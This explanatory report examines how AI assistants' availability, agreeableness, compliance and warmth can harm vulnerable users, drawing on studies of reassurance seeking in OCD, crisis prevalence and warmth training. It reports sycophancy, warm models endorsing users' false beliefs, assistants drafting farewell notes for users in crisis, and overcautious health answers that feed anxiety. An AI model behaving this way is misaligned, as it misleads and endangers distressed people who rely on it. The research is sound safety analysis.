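# When an AI assistant's helpful traits harm vulnerable users

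## Which traits are at issue, and who is a vulnerable user?

An AI assistant is a conversational program that runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Two of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use them mainly for work, study and writing, though some also discuss their marriages, medical symptoms or emotional crises with them. Developers have made these assistants friendly, available at any hour, quick to answer, inclined to agree with users and willing to do what they ask. Most people find these traits convenient or comforting, but the same traits may harm a minority of users, such as someone in a suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode, or someone who cannot stop asking whether they are ill.

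### How an assistant gets its manner

A model trained only to continue text has no settled manner, so developers give it one through further training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its replies get high predicted ratings. In some of the many variants, another language model does the judging. When human approval is the target, training favours whatever people like as they read it, and ratings given at that moment don't measure how the advice later turned out.

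There is some evidence that a user's momentary approval is a poor guide to their interests when an exchange risks distorting their beliefs, values or actions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for this risk, which it calls disempowerment potential. Anthropic's summary of the work also analyses conversations that users had chosen to rate. Exchanges with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have acted on distorted value judgements or on Claude's scripts, in some cases by sending a message they later regretted. Users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs kept rating their conversations favourably. People who rate conversations are probably not typical, and the analysis does not show that such ratings trained Claude's behaviour.

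The second influence is the behaviour specification, a developer's written account of how its model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or outside business can override, from defaults, the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference. The manner described above consists almost entirely of defaults, which the conversation or the assistant's instructions can change. Models can also fail to follow their specification. OpenAI concedes that training may lag behind the document, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or generalise to new situations in unintended ways.

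Lastly, the company that runs a product can add its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. These instructions can make the same model a brisk tutor in one product and an affectionate companion in another, so findings about one product may not apply to others.

### Four traits and their near neighbours

Availability means answering at any hour, without delay, fatigue or limit on repetition. A friend is asleep at three in the morning and gets short-tempered on the tenth call about the same lump. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) says that Claude, unlike a person, does not get tired or distracted, or have bad days. This helps people who need support at night, and participants in a survey by Sentio on AI and mental health described the assistant as company when no one else was there.

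Availability is different from engagement-seeking, which is design that pulls people back or keeps them talking. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to optimise for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An assistant could fully honour that commitment and still answer the five-hundredth version of one anxious question. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users interact with the chatbot for over three hours straight. If unlimited availability harms anyone, it is more likely to be someone in that group than the typical teenager, so average use is weak evidence about harm.

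Agreeableness is the tendency to go along with the user's views, plans and account of events. Ordinary conversation depends on a good deal of it, since a tenant who wants help with a complaint should not first have to prove that the boiler is broken. Sycophancy is agreeableness at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured it with an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations (quoted in Willison, 2026), but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On both subjects, the assistant often has little to go on beyond the user's own account.

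Compliance means doing what the user asks, as asked. It concerns actions, while agreeableness concerns opinions. An assistant can tell a user that resigning is a mistake and still write the resignation letter, or admire a plan and decline to carry it out. Compliance lets people get help without having to justify their requests. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that opens by demanding an ethical justification violates the Model Spec. Compliance also differs from helpfulness, because what a person requests is usually, but not always, what would help them. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model variants with simulated users in crisis. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task,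 such as drafting farewell notes.

Warmth is friendly, caring and intimate expression. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* reports that people who lean on chatbots in hard times have told researchers they value the "human-like sensitivity" of the replies. Warmth and agreement vary independently, though everyday speech barely distinguishes them. OpenAI has published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply warmly thanks the user for speaking up and acknowledges the fear, but disagrees with the belief: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." A curt "Yes, they are targeting you" would agree without warmth, and would be far worse for this user.

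When OpenAI made ChatGPT friendlier in November 2025, a spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours in the model, and that the company can train and test them independently. The two concepts are distinct however a model is trained. But whether a developer can in practice increase one without increasing the other is an empirical question, and a company's assurance is weak evidence. Even complete separation would leave another concern, because an isolated person might grow attached to a warm assistant that never flattered them.

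The traits appear together in real replies, which makes them hard to study separately. Another of OpenAI's samples shows how the model should answer someone who prefers chatbots to people. The reply tries to correct too much attachment by encouraging the user towards human company, but it also advertises the model's availability: "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud."

### Vulnerability as a condition

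A vulnerable user here means a person whose present condition makes an ordinary response more likely to harm them. The condition may be brief, and it does not require a diagnosis. A person can be vulnerable for two weeks after a death or a divorce, and someone with bipolar disorder can be well for years. Axios recounts the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had no previous mental illness. He asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi, and the conversations that followed drew him into delusional beliefs. In its disempowerment research, Anthropic similarly rates vulnerability on a scale from a stable user with good support to someone in acute crisis, and counts a major disruption in a person's life as a source of vulnerability.

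Crises and compulsive patterns do damage at different speeds. A crisis is an acute state in which a single wrong response can do serious harm quickly, such as suicidal thinking, psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a state of high energy, grandiose ideas and little need for sleep). A compulsive pattern is behaviour that a person repeats for short-term relief or reward despite its longer-term harm, such as checking, problem gambling or reassurance seeking (asking again and again to be told that a feared thing is not so). In a compulsive pattern, each reply can be accurate, kind and harmless on its own, but the harm builds up over many repetitions.

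Whether a reply is good or bad depends on what the user does next, so the same words can help one person and harm another. Suppose a user describes a mole and the assistant answers, correctly, that it sounds harmless and that a doctor can check it. One person reads this and goes to bed. Another feels relief for ten minutes and then asks about the mole's left edge, and the relief is part of what keeps them asking. Or suppose a user wants a letter telling their family how much they have meant. Writing it is a kindness to someone who is emigrating, but it helps someone who is planning suicide to prepare.

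An assistant's default behavior has to work for every user, and it naturally suits the more common case. OpenAI points out that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. A crisis may be visible in a single message, but compulsive patterns are harder to detect because they appear only across many. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss what builds up over time.

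### How many people

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, around 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first two rates come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The attachment rate also comes to about 1.2 million, though the groups overlap.

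To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations in real traffic. Because the conditions are rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimates. For example, if 700 of a million users (0.07%) showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would flag 630 true cases and about 1,000 false ones. Counting every flag would give a rate of 0.16%, more than double the true rate. OpenAI itself describes this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop.

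Other errors lead to undercounting. The count misses people who write nothing about their state, and if crises are short, many more people have one over a year than in any single week. The rates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anything, since people with these conditions would be among its users anyway.

According to the same post, possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages. If these users write about as much as anyone else, roughly six in seven of their messages show no such signs, so they may be hard to recognize from a single message.

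OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of the same kind, and Bentley and colleagues (2026) still cite the figure of 1.2 million in *JMIR AI*. The user base had grown to more than a billion people a week by the time OpenAI published *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the old rates, that would mean about 700,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning, but nobody outside the company can tell whether those rates still hold.

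In later data from one week in December 2025, Anthropic classified about one Claude conversation in 300 as showing severe vulnerability, one in 1,200 as showing severe attachment and one in 2,500 as showing severe dependency. These are shares of conversations, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's percentages, which are shares of people.

Emotional use is much more common than crisis, though how common depends on what is counted. For its 2025 study of support and companionship, Anthropic began with about 4.5 million conversations, which its appendix dates to two weeks in April of that year. An automated tool removed writing tasks such as stories and kept exchanges in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay for emotional or psychological reasons. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than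 0.5% of the total. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, and users' language typically became slightly more positive as they went on. Anthropic cautions that this change could simply reflect people stating their problem first and discussing it afterwards. Because the study covered only adults, did not examine extreme use or the reinforcement of delusions, and did not follow individuals over time, it describes typical use and provides little evidence about the people most at risk.

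Surveys give much higher numbers. In *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, 24% of a sample of American adults reported using language models for their mental health. The two results are compatible, because someone who asks one anxious question and a hundred about spreadsheets counts as a user in a survey but adds very little to the mental health share of a log. The definition of mental health use matters as much. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, describes an assessment of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the mental health share was 0.21% counting only real people seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% counting every conversation where the subject came up.

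None of these counts covers compulsive patterns. OpenAI used three categories: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance. Someone who asks about the same mole every night fits none of them. The number of such users is unknown.

| Trait | Ordinary benefit | Condition in which it is suspected of doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Help at any hour, with no limit on questions | Compulsive patterns, above all reassurance seeking |
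| Agreeableness | Easy conversation, without having to prove every statement | Psychosis or mania; one-sided accounts of a personal conflict |
| Compliance | Practical help without having to justify the request | Suicidal crisis; other states in which the request serves the illness |
| Warmth | Comfort, and ease in raising painful subjects | Loneliness and emotional reliance |

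## How does constant availability feed compulsive reassurance seeking?

Concern about an AI assistant's unlimited availability comes mainly from clinicians who treat three conditions in which people may ask for reassurance over and over. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), unwanted thoughts (obsessions) cause distress, and the person repeats certain acts (compulsions) to reduce it. People with health anxiety fear that they have or will get a serious illness. Panic disorder brings sudden attacks of intense fear, often with a pounding heart or chest pain that feels like a heart attack.

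### The loop

The cycle begins with an intrusive doubt, such as whether the door is locked, whether a lump is cancer, or whether a passing thought makes someone a bad person. The person becomes anxious and asks somebody, and the answer relieves the anxiety. That relief rewards asking, so when the doubt returns, the urge to ask is a little stronger. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an act becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. An accurate answer can relieve anxiety as well as a false one, so it can strengthen the habit just as much.

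Because each answer brings relief, someone who always asks also never learns that the anxiety would have faded by itself, or that they could have gone to bed without an answer. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) points out that people with OCD often seek reassurance covertly, and ask for more when an answer doesn't feel certain enough. Ordinary requests for support have a different purpose. A parent who asks a nurse about a rash wants to know what to do about it, whereas someone compulsively seeking reassurance wants the doubt to stop, and no answer stops it for long.

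### Accommodation and response prevention

Families often become part of the cycle. A husband who confirms every night that the stove is off relieves his wife's anxiety but helps keep the disorder going. Clinicians call this accommodation. According to Zaboski and colleagues, when relatives take part in a patient's rituals, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. Part of this link may exist because sicker patients ask for reassurance more often and are harder to refuse.

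The standard behavioural treatment, exposure and response prevention, withholds the relief on purpose. The patient faces what they fear and then refrains from the compulsion. Someone afraid of contamination might touch a door handle, predict that they will fall ill or that the anxiety will become unbearable, and then neither wash nor ask anyone whether the handle was safe. In time, they find that the prediction was wrong. According to the current theory, inhibitory learning, this creates a memory of safety that competes with the original fear but doesn't erase it. The learning is driven by the gap between what the patient predicted and what happened, so the patient has to stay uncertain long enough to see the prediction fail. If someone reassures them five minutes into the exercise, the uncertainty ends too early, and they can credit the reassurance for the good outcome.

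Meta-analyses find large effects for this treatment, which gives some support to the theory of the loop. The theory also explains why therapists often coach relatives to stop answering requests for reassurance. A chatbot that answers the same questions could undo that work without the therapist or the family knowing.

### What a chatbot adds to a relative or a search engine

Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a patient's surroundings can preserve or remove. In their account, it depends on how fast an answer comes, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, what it takes to get, and how many times the person can ask before the source refuses.

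A sister can give only so much reassurance. She needs sleep, loses patience, hesitates, knows little about lymph nodes, and may point out the pattern. A search engine responds instantly, for free, and as often as someone asks, but its pages cover the general case, and the searcher has to look through them for anything that matches their own fear. Even so, some people search compulsively about their health and feel worse for it, a pattern psychologists call cyberchondria. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety.

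A chatbot replies as fast as a search engine and, like a person, can answer the exact question. A user worried about a mole can mention its left edge, an aunt's melanoma and last summer's sunburn, and get a reply that covers all three. If the reply leaves a gap, the user can rephrase the question until it doesn't. One member of an online OCD forum complained that Google also reassures but doesn't get into specifics the way ChatGPT does (Barkhuff, 2026, *Reassurance Robots*; post reworded to protect the writer's privacy). Zaboski and colleagues compare the chatbot to an oversized painted beak, which herring gull chicks peck more vigorously than a parent's real one. In their view, a fluent, unhesitating answer is an exaggerated version of the reassurance that people give.

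The argument applies to people who get relief from an answer, not to all anxious users, so Zaboski and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in OCD. They also expect it in body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, because a user can upload photographs and ask about them indefinitely. They expect little effect in compulsive hair pulling, where relief comes from the act itself. The effect should also vary between products and between versions of the same product, because a model that hedges more gives users less certainty.

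### Six messages about one lump

In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, patients at a German psychotherapy clinic said they had repeatedly asked chatbots whether a bodily symptom could mean severe illness. One gave the example of asking, while anxious, what swollen lymph nodes feel like and whether they could be cancer.

At 10 p.m. the man describes the lump as pea-sized, tender and easy to move, and asks whether it is cancer. The assistant answers much as a good doctor might. It says that lymph nodes often swell after an infection and usually go down within two weeks. It advises him to see a doctor if the lump lasts longer, grows, or feels hard and fixed, or if he loses weight or sweats heavily at night.

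Ten minutes later he asks what "hard" means, and the assistant explains the difference between a rubbery lump and a stony one. He presses the lump to compare. In his third message he says it is now sorer, and the assistant correctly answers that pressing a swollen node can make it sore. Around midnight he writes that his T-shirt feels damp and asks if this counts as night sweats. The assistant explains that doctors mean sweats that soak the sheets, and that a warm room could explain a damp shirt. Next he asks for the odds of lymphoma at his age, and the assistant truthfully tells him they are very low. At one in the morning he objects that the assistant has never felt the lump, and asks if it is sure. It answers, kindly and truthfully, that it can't examine him but that everything he has described fits a harmless node.

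Each reply needs little correction on its own, but the later ones kept giving him something to ask about. The first contained all the medical advice he needed, and nothing about the lump changed afterwards except for soreness from his own pressing. He read the list of warning signs and checked himself for each one, and when the assistant admitted it couldn't examine him, he doubted again whether the lump was harmless. He asked five more times that night, and each time the fear went away for a while.

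More cautious replies wouldn't solve this. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that overcautious health answers can fuel health anxiety. More warnings and another recommendation to see a doctor would have given this man more to check. A bare refusal would also serve him badly, since it would leave him frightened and alone, and he could easily turn to another chatbot.

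A better reply to the sixth message might read: "You've asked about this lump in several ways tonight, and it sounds like a frightening evening. Each answer seems to have helped for only a few minutes, so I don't think another would do much good. The plan from earlier is still to see a doctor if the lump is there in two weeks, or sooner if something clearly changes. Until then, you could try leaving it alone and letting the question stay open. The urge to ask may get stronger before it fades. What could you do for the next half hour that has nothing to do with your neck?"

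This reply takes the fear seriously without weighing the evidence again. It keeps the medical advice but doesn't repeat the list of warning signs, because he would check himself against it. It explains why it is declining and makes no diagnosis. If he had written that he was struggling to swallow, that would have been a new symptom, and he would have needed a medical answer however many times he had already asked. The reply follows the logic of response prevention, but that argument is theoretical, and no study seems to have compared replies like it with ordinary ones.

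### What users and clinicians report

Barkhuff searched a popular OCD forum on Reddit for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and analysed the first 100 suitable posts. In 35, people described obsessions about AI, such as a fear of being falsely accused of cheating with it. In 31, they described using AI to carry out compulsions by seeking reassurance, confessing, or handing over decisions. Many of these posters used clinical vocabulary, knew what they were doing and asked others how to stop. Barkhuff, who has personal experience of OCD, coded the posts alone. People who already had a problem with AI were the most likely to mention it, so the 31 posts show that the pattern exists but not how common it is among people with OCD.

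Some posters had turned to a chatbot to spare their families. One wrote that friends probably believed the OCD had improved, since the questions now went to ChatGPT instead of to them. If that is common, chatbot use may hide the compulsion from the people best placed to notice it.

Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, followed a patient with generalised anxiety and depression whose employer had introduced her to ChatGPT for customer emails. Over about two years, she began to use it whenever she felt uncertain. She used it several times a day during a break-up or while applying to graduate schools, but could go days without it in calmer periods. She asked whether her drafts sounded aggressive, revised them and asked again. She also asked for predictions about her applications, even though the answers increased her distress. Because she knew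 that chatbots flatter, she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its replies, then asked whether it was just saying that. She felt more confident in the short term but trusted her own judgement less over time. Armstrong took no standardised measurements and does not claim that ChatGPT caused the decline.

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis, one respondent wrote that a chatbot's answer had raised existing health anxiety "to epic proportions". Elias Aboujaoude, who runs Stanford's OCD clinic, told Crisis Now that over the previous six to ten months it had become more evident that chatbots may be reinforcing patients' reassurance seeking and perfectionism. Clinicians mostly meet people who are already unwell, so their impressions can't show how often anxious people use chatbots without trouble.

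*Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 adults who said they had OCD. The interviews provide little evidence on whether constant availability feeds reassurance seeking, because they took place in 2024 and the interview guide contained only one question about AI, which concerned its use by clinicians. Participants mainly worried about accuracy, privacy and the loss of human contact. Several valued the reassurance that a therapist gives, though Mokhtar and colleagues caution that OCD itself may have shaped that preference.

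### Three years of panic

The only long record comes from a single person. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) examines the lead author's use of ChatGPT between May 2023 and July 2026, while he was living with panic disorder. It reconstructs 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms from 87 conversations, personal records, and the accounts of friends, relatives and clinicians. He used ChatGPT in 31 of the episodes. Of the 792 replies he sorted by main role, 114 served to reassure him and 97 to interrupt his checking, so ChatGPT took part in the reassurance loop but also fairly often discouraged it.

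In one episode, a man who was dizzy and afraid of sudden death told ChatGPT that his blood pressure was 150/90, and it replied that this number alone was not an emergency. He measured again and reported a higher figure, and ChatGPT began to question the measuring. When he wrote that the reading was "finally" 125/79, ChatGPT pointed to that word, said that a normal number had become his permission to calm down, and told him to stop measuring. He mentioned only then that he had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour. The record doesn't show whether he stopped.

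ChatGPT did not always stick to a stopping point. In January 2026 it told him that he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if his readings stayed within a certain range for the next 48 to 72 hours. When he immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now, ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria. On another occasion he mentioned that he had taken his prescribed sedative, and ChatGPT listed its serious side effects. His panic had begun to ease, but now he had new bodily signs to watch for.

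Even so, he improved over the three years. His full panic attacks became much less frequent, and an explanation of how rapid breathing causes numbness in the hands made that symptom much less frightening. He felt less caught in cycles of searching for illnesses than he had with search engines. But he was also taking medication for much of this time and seeing a counsellor every month, so nobody can say what ChatGPT contributed. He was also the only person who coded his conversations.

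He also called friends and family much less often during attacks, which he and they regarded as progress. From the outside, this looks the same as the change described by Barkhuff's forum member, whose friends noticed only that the questions had stopped. Fewer calls could mean either that someone is recovering or that they now get reassurance elsewhere.

### Does the chatbot make the disorder worse?

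The evidence so far shows that some people use chatbots compulsively for reassurance, but not whether this leaves them more ill than they would have been with only relatives and a search engine. Zaboski and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no study had yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure therapy depends on. They base their own argument on the similarity between a chatbot's answers and a relative's.

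Some findings appear to conflict with this. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people prone to health anxiety reported that AI calmed them where web searches had frightened them, and the study credits AI with interrupting cycles of reassurance seeking. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, found that people who trusted AI more reported smaller increases in anxiety (rank correlation −0.54).

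For some users this is surely a real benefit, because a better explanation can end a worry that a page of alarming search results would have prolonged. But people caught in the reassurance loop would also feel calmer straight after an answer. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* cites research by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues (2016) in which checking symptoms online left people with high health anxiety more anxious, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. If a chatbot gives highly anxious people the relief that a search engine didn't, it might free them from the cycle or give them a stronger reason to come back. To tell which, researchers would need to know what these people did an hour later and the next day, which neither study tracked.

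Other studies find weak effects or none, though they measured something other than reassurance seeking. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 200 students in Paraguay. Those who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher on a scale of chatbot dependence, but the link disappeared after adjustment for background and course of study. The scale covers general reliance and excessive trust, so a student who can't write an essay without a chatbot might score as high as one who asks it about the same lump every night.

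*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with simulated users. The models' behaviour caused less concern with OCD than with any of the other four conditions, and less when users wanted reassurance than when they wanted anything else. Concern rose as conversations went on, but each conversation had at most ten exchanges, and the study did not simulate users returning night after night.

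The closest 2026 study to a trial of this question is *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a feasibility study that randomly assigned people to an automated therapy product or to ChatGPT. Anxiety fell slightly in both groups, though neither change was statistically significant. The study did not show that ChatGPT makes the average user more anxious, but it did not test reassurance seeking, and an average could easily hide harm to a few compulsive users.

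Zaboski and colleagues describe how to test the theory properly. People would record each episode of reassurance on their phones, and researchers would compare how soon the urge returned after a chatbot's answer and after a similar answer from a person. If the urge took as long or longer to return after the chatbot's answer, that would count against the theory. Another experiment would vary whether replies were immediate or delayed, tailored or generic, and limited or unlimited in number. It could show whether availability causes the harm or whether certainty and tailoring matter more. Two surveys should at least provide better evidence than forum posts. The University of Chicago's *Notification of Exempt Determination* (2025) cleared a pilot study of chatbot use in OCD, and Smith, in *Artificial Intelligence and Reassurance Seeking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, is recruiting people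 to examine whether such use is associated with more severe symptoms. Neither survey's results appear to have been published.

### Chatbots as an aid to treatment

The traits that make a chatbot a convenient source of reassurance could also make it useful between therapy sessions. It is available when a patient feels the urge to seek reassurance, and it can help them practice resisting it. One of Mokhtar and colleagues' interviewees thought AI would be good at writing scripts for exposure exercises. The psychiatric hospital Sheppard Pratt suggests asking a chatbot to create a log of exposures. It also advises patients to tell the chatbot to remember that they have OCD and to stop giving them reassurance or certainty, much as a therapist would coach a relative to do.

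Models follow such an instruction imperfectly, and a distressed person can open a new conversation or a different product where it doesn't apply. Zaboski and colleagues warn that checking whether the instruction still works could itself become a compulsion. They would prioritize gradual response prevention for chatbot use. At first the patient asks one question, with no follow-up or rephrasing. Later the patient makes small decisions before consulting the chatbot, then without consulting it, and eventually does the same with larger ones. Zaboski and colleagues also propose five other strategies, which are education about the loop, keeping a record of use, practice in tolerating distress, work on the beliefs behind the urge, and instructions to the chatbot. They state that none of the six has been evaluated for feasibility, acceptability or efficacy.

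One suggested way to tell helpful use from compulsive use is to ask how the patient knew when to stop. A patient who asks for ten exposure exercises and starts on the first has stopped because the task is done. If the patient instead keeps having the list rewritten until it feels right, they are following the same rule as someone who washes their hands until they feel clean.

All of these measures depend on the user knowing what is wrong. Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of OCD cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed. These people have no therapist to set the steps and no reason to give a chatbot special instructions, so their only protection is the assistant's default behavior.

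## What does warmth do to lonely or distressed users?

Lonely people may return to an assistant for its company, which warmth makes pleasant. Warmth could harm lonely or distressed users in two ways. Training a model to sound warmer may make it less accurate, which is a problem for distressed users who rely on what it tells them. Warmth may also build an attachment that displaces relationships with other people, even if every answer is correct. Experiments on models give fairly strong evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy. Trials and surveys of users support the idea that warmth builds attachment, but they provide much less evidence that this attachment displaces other relationships.

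### Warmer models make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models from 2024 to be warmer and compared each with its original version. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and four smaller ones from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style. The instructions, printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use caring language, validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend while preserving every factual detail. The researchers then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

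The original and warm models answered the same questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average in its results.

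The gap in error rates between warm models and the originals grew most when the user sounded sad, reaching 11.9 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by adding a personal sentence to each question, about the user's mood, their relationship with the model or how much was at stake. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, and deference towards the model narrowed it to 5.2 points. Warm models were also worse at correcting false beliefs, with an error rate 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated one. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

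A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives a more dangerous case. Most models will say the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". Suppose a recently widowed man writes that he has felt low for weeks, now has chest pain, and thinks coughing will get him through it. A good reply can be very kind about his wife's death, but it has to tell him that coughing won't help and that he should call an ambulance now.

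Training a model for kindness can make it less correct, even though a reply can easily be both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so a model that learns a warm tone from human writing may also learn to soften the truth. People who rate replies may also reward warmth over correctness, and later training could amplify that.

The experiment rules out several simpler explanations. Any extra training might have damaged the models, so the researchers retrained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Their replies were shorter, but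 a 7-point gap in error rates remained after adjusting for length. Three of the models also tended to make more errors when they were only told to be warm in a system prompt, though this effect was smaller and less consistent.

It is less clear that tone alone did the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a random sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals. If 3% of all the rewrites had softened a fact, a sample of that size would have about a one-in-five chance of missing them all. Some agreement may therefore have entered the training data along with the warmth. This hardly matters to a company that trains its model the same way, because the same thing could happen to its own data, but it does matter for whether the problem can be fixed. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement such as a skilled therapist's replies, and they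 leave open whether either would work.

The experiment shows that developers can't assume warmth and sycophancy are independent, and that they need to test warm models with sad users who are wrong about something, because the standard tests that Ibrahim and colleagues ran would have missed most of the damage. It doesn't refute OpenAI's assurance that it can train the two traits separately, since the company's own training is more elaborate and its newer models may do better.

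### A dial for warmth

To learn what warmth does to people, researchers need to vary it while keeping everything else the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by using a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The researchers tested a Llama model at five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (unmodified) to +1 (the most "relationship-seeking"). Relationship-seeking includes warmth, but also joking, claiming feelings and life experiences, and gradually revealing more about oneself.

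Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,028 British adults to the five settings. Participants talked with their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

The main comparison is between people whose model was set above zero, which made it relationship-seeking, and people whose model was set below zero. On scales from 0 to 100, the first group felt 10 points better understood, 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They rated their model 11 points more engaging than the other group rated theirs in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, and they never rated it as more helpful. Over the month,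 participants felt less understood but sadder about parting, and both trends were steeper with the relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less.

A company that tuned its model on users' ratings of single conversations would therefore make it warmer than those users would want a month later.

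Attachment peaked at +0.5, and people liked the model less at the strongest setting, +1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. They placed the typical 2025 model at 0.28 on the same scale, a little closer to the peak than to zero.

After four weeks, the relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimated difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.10, so any average effect was probably small. Warm chatbots don't seem to displace friends and family for the average person who uses one for ten minutes a day over a month.

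Some people may be more susceptible than average. Kirk and colleagues classified participants by how their ratings changed, and 23% came to like their model less while feeling sadder about parting from it. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters. These figures justify a closer look, but they are not rates of addiction. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose their model, and it is normal to feel some regret when a month-long daily habit ends.

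The topic of conversation had a small effect of its own. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy. To see whether personal conversations did harm or merely failed to help, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked with a model only once. Relative to them, the policy group had improved and the personal group had not changed. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned between the studies, but it suggests that a month of personal conversations with a chatbot had little effect on emotional health.

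### Time spent with a chatbot

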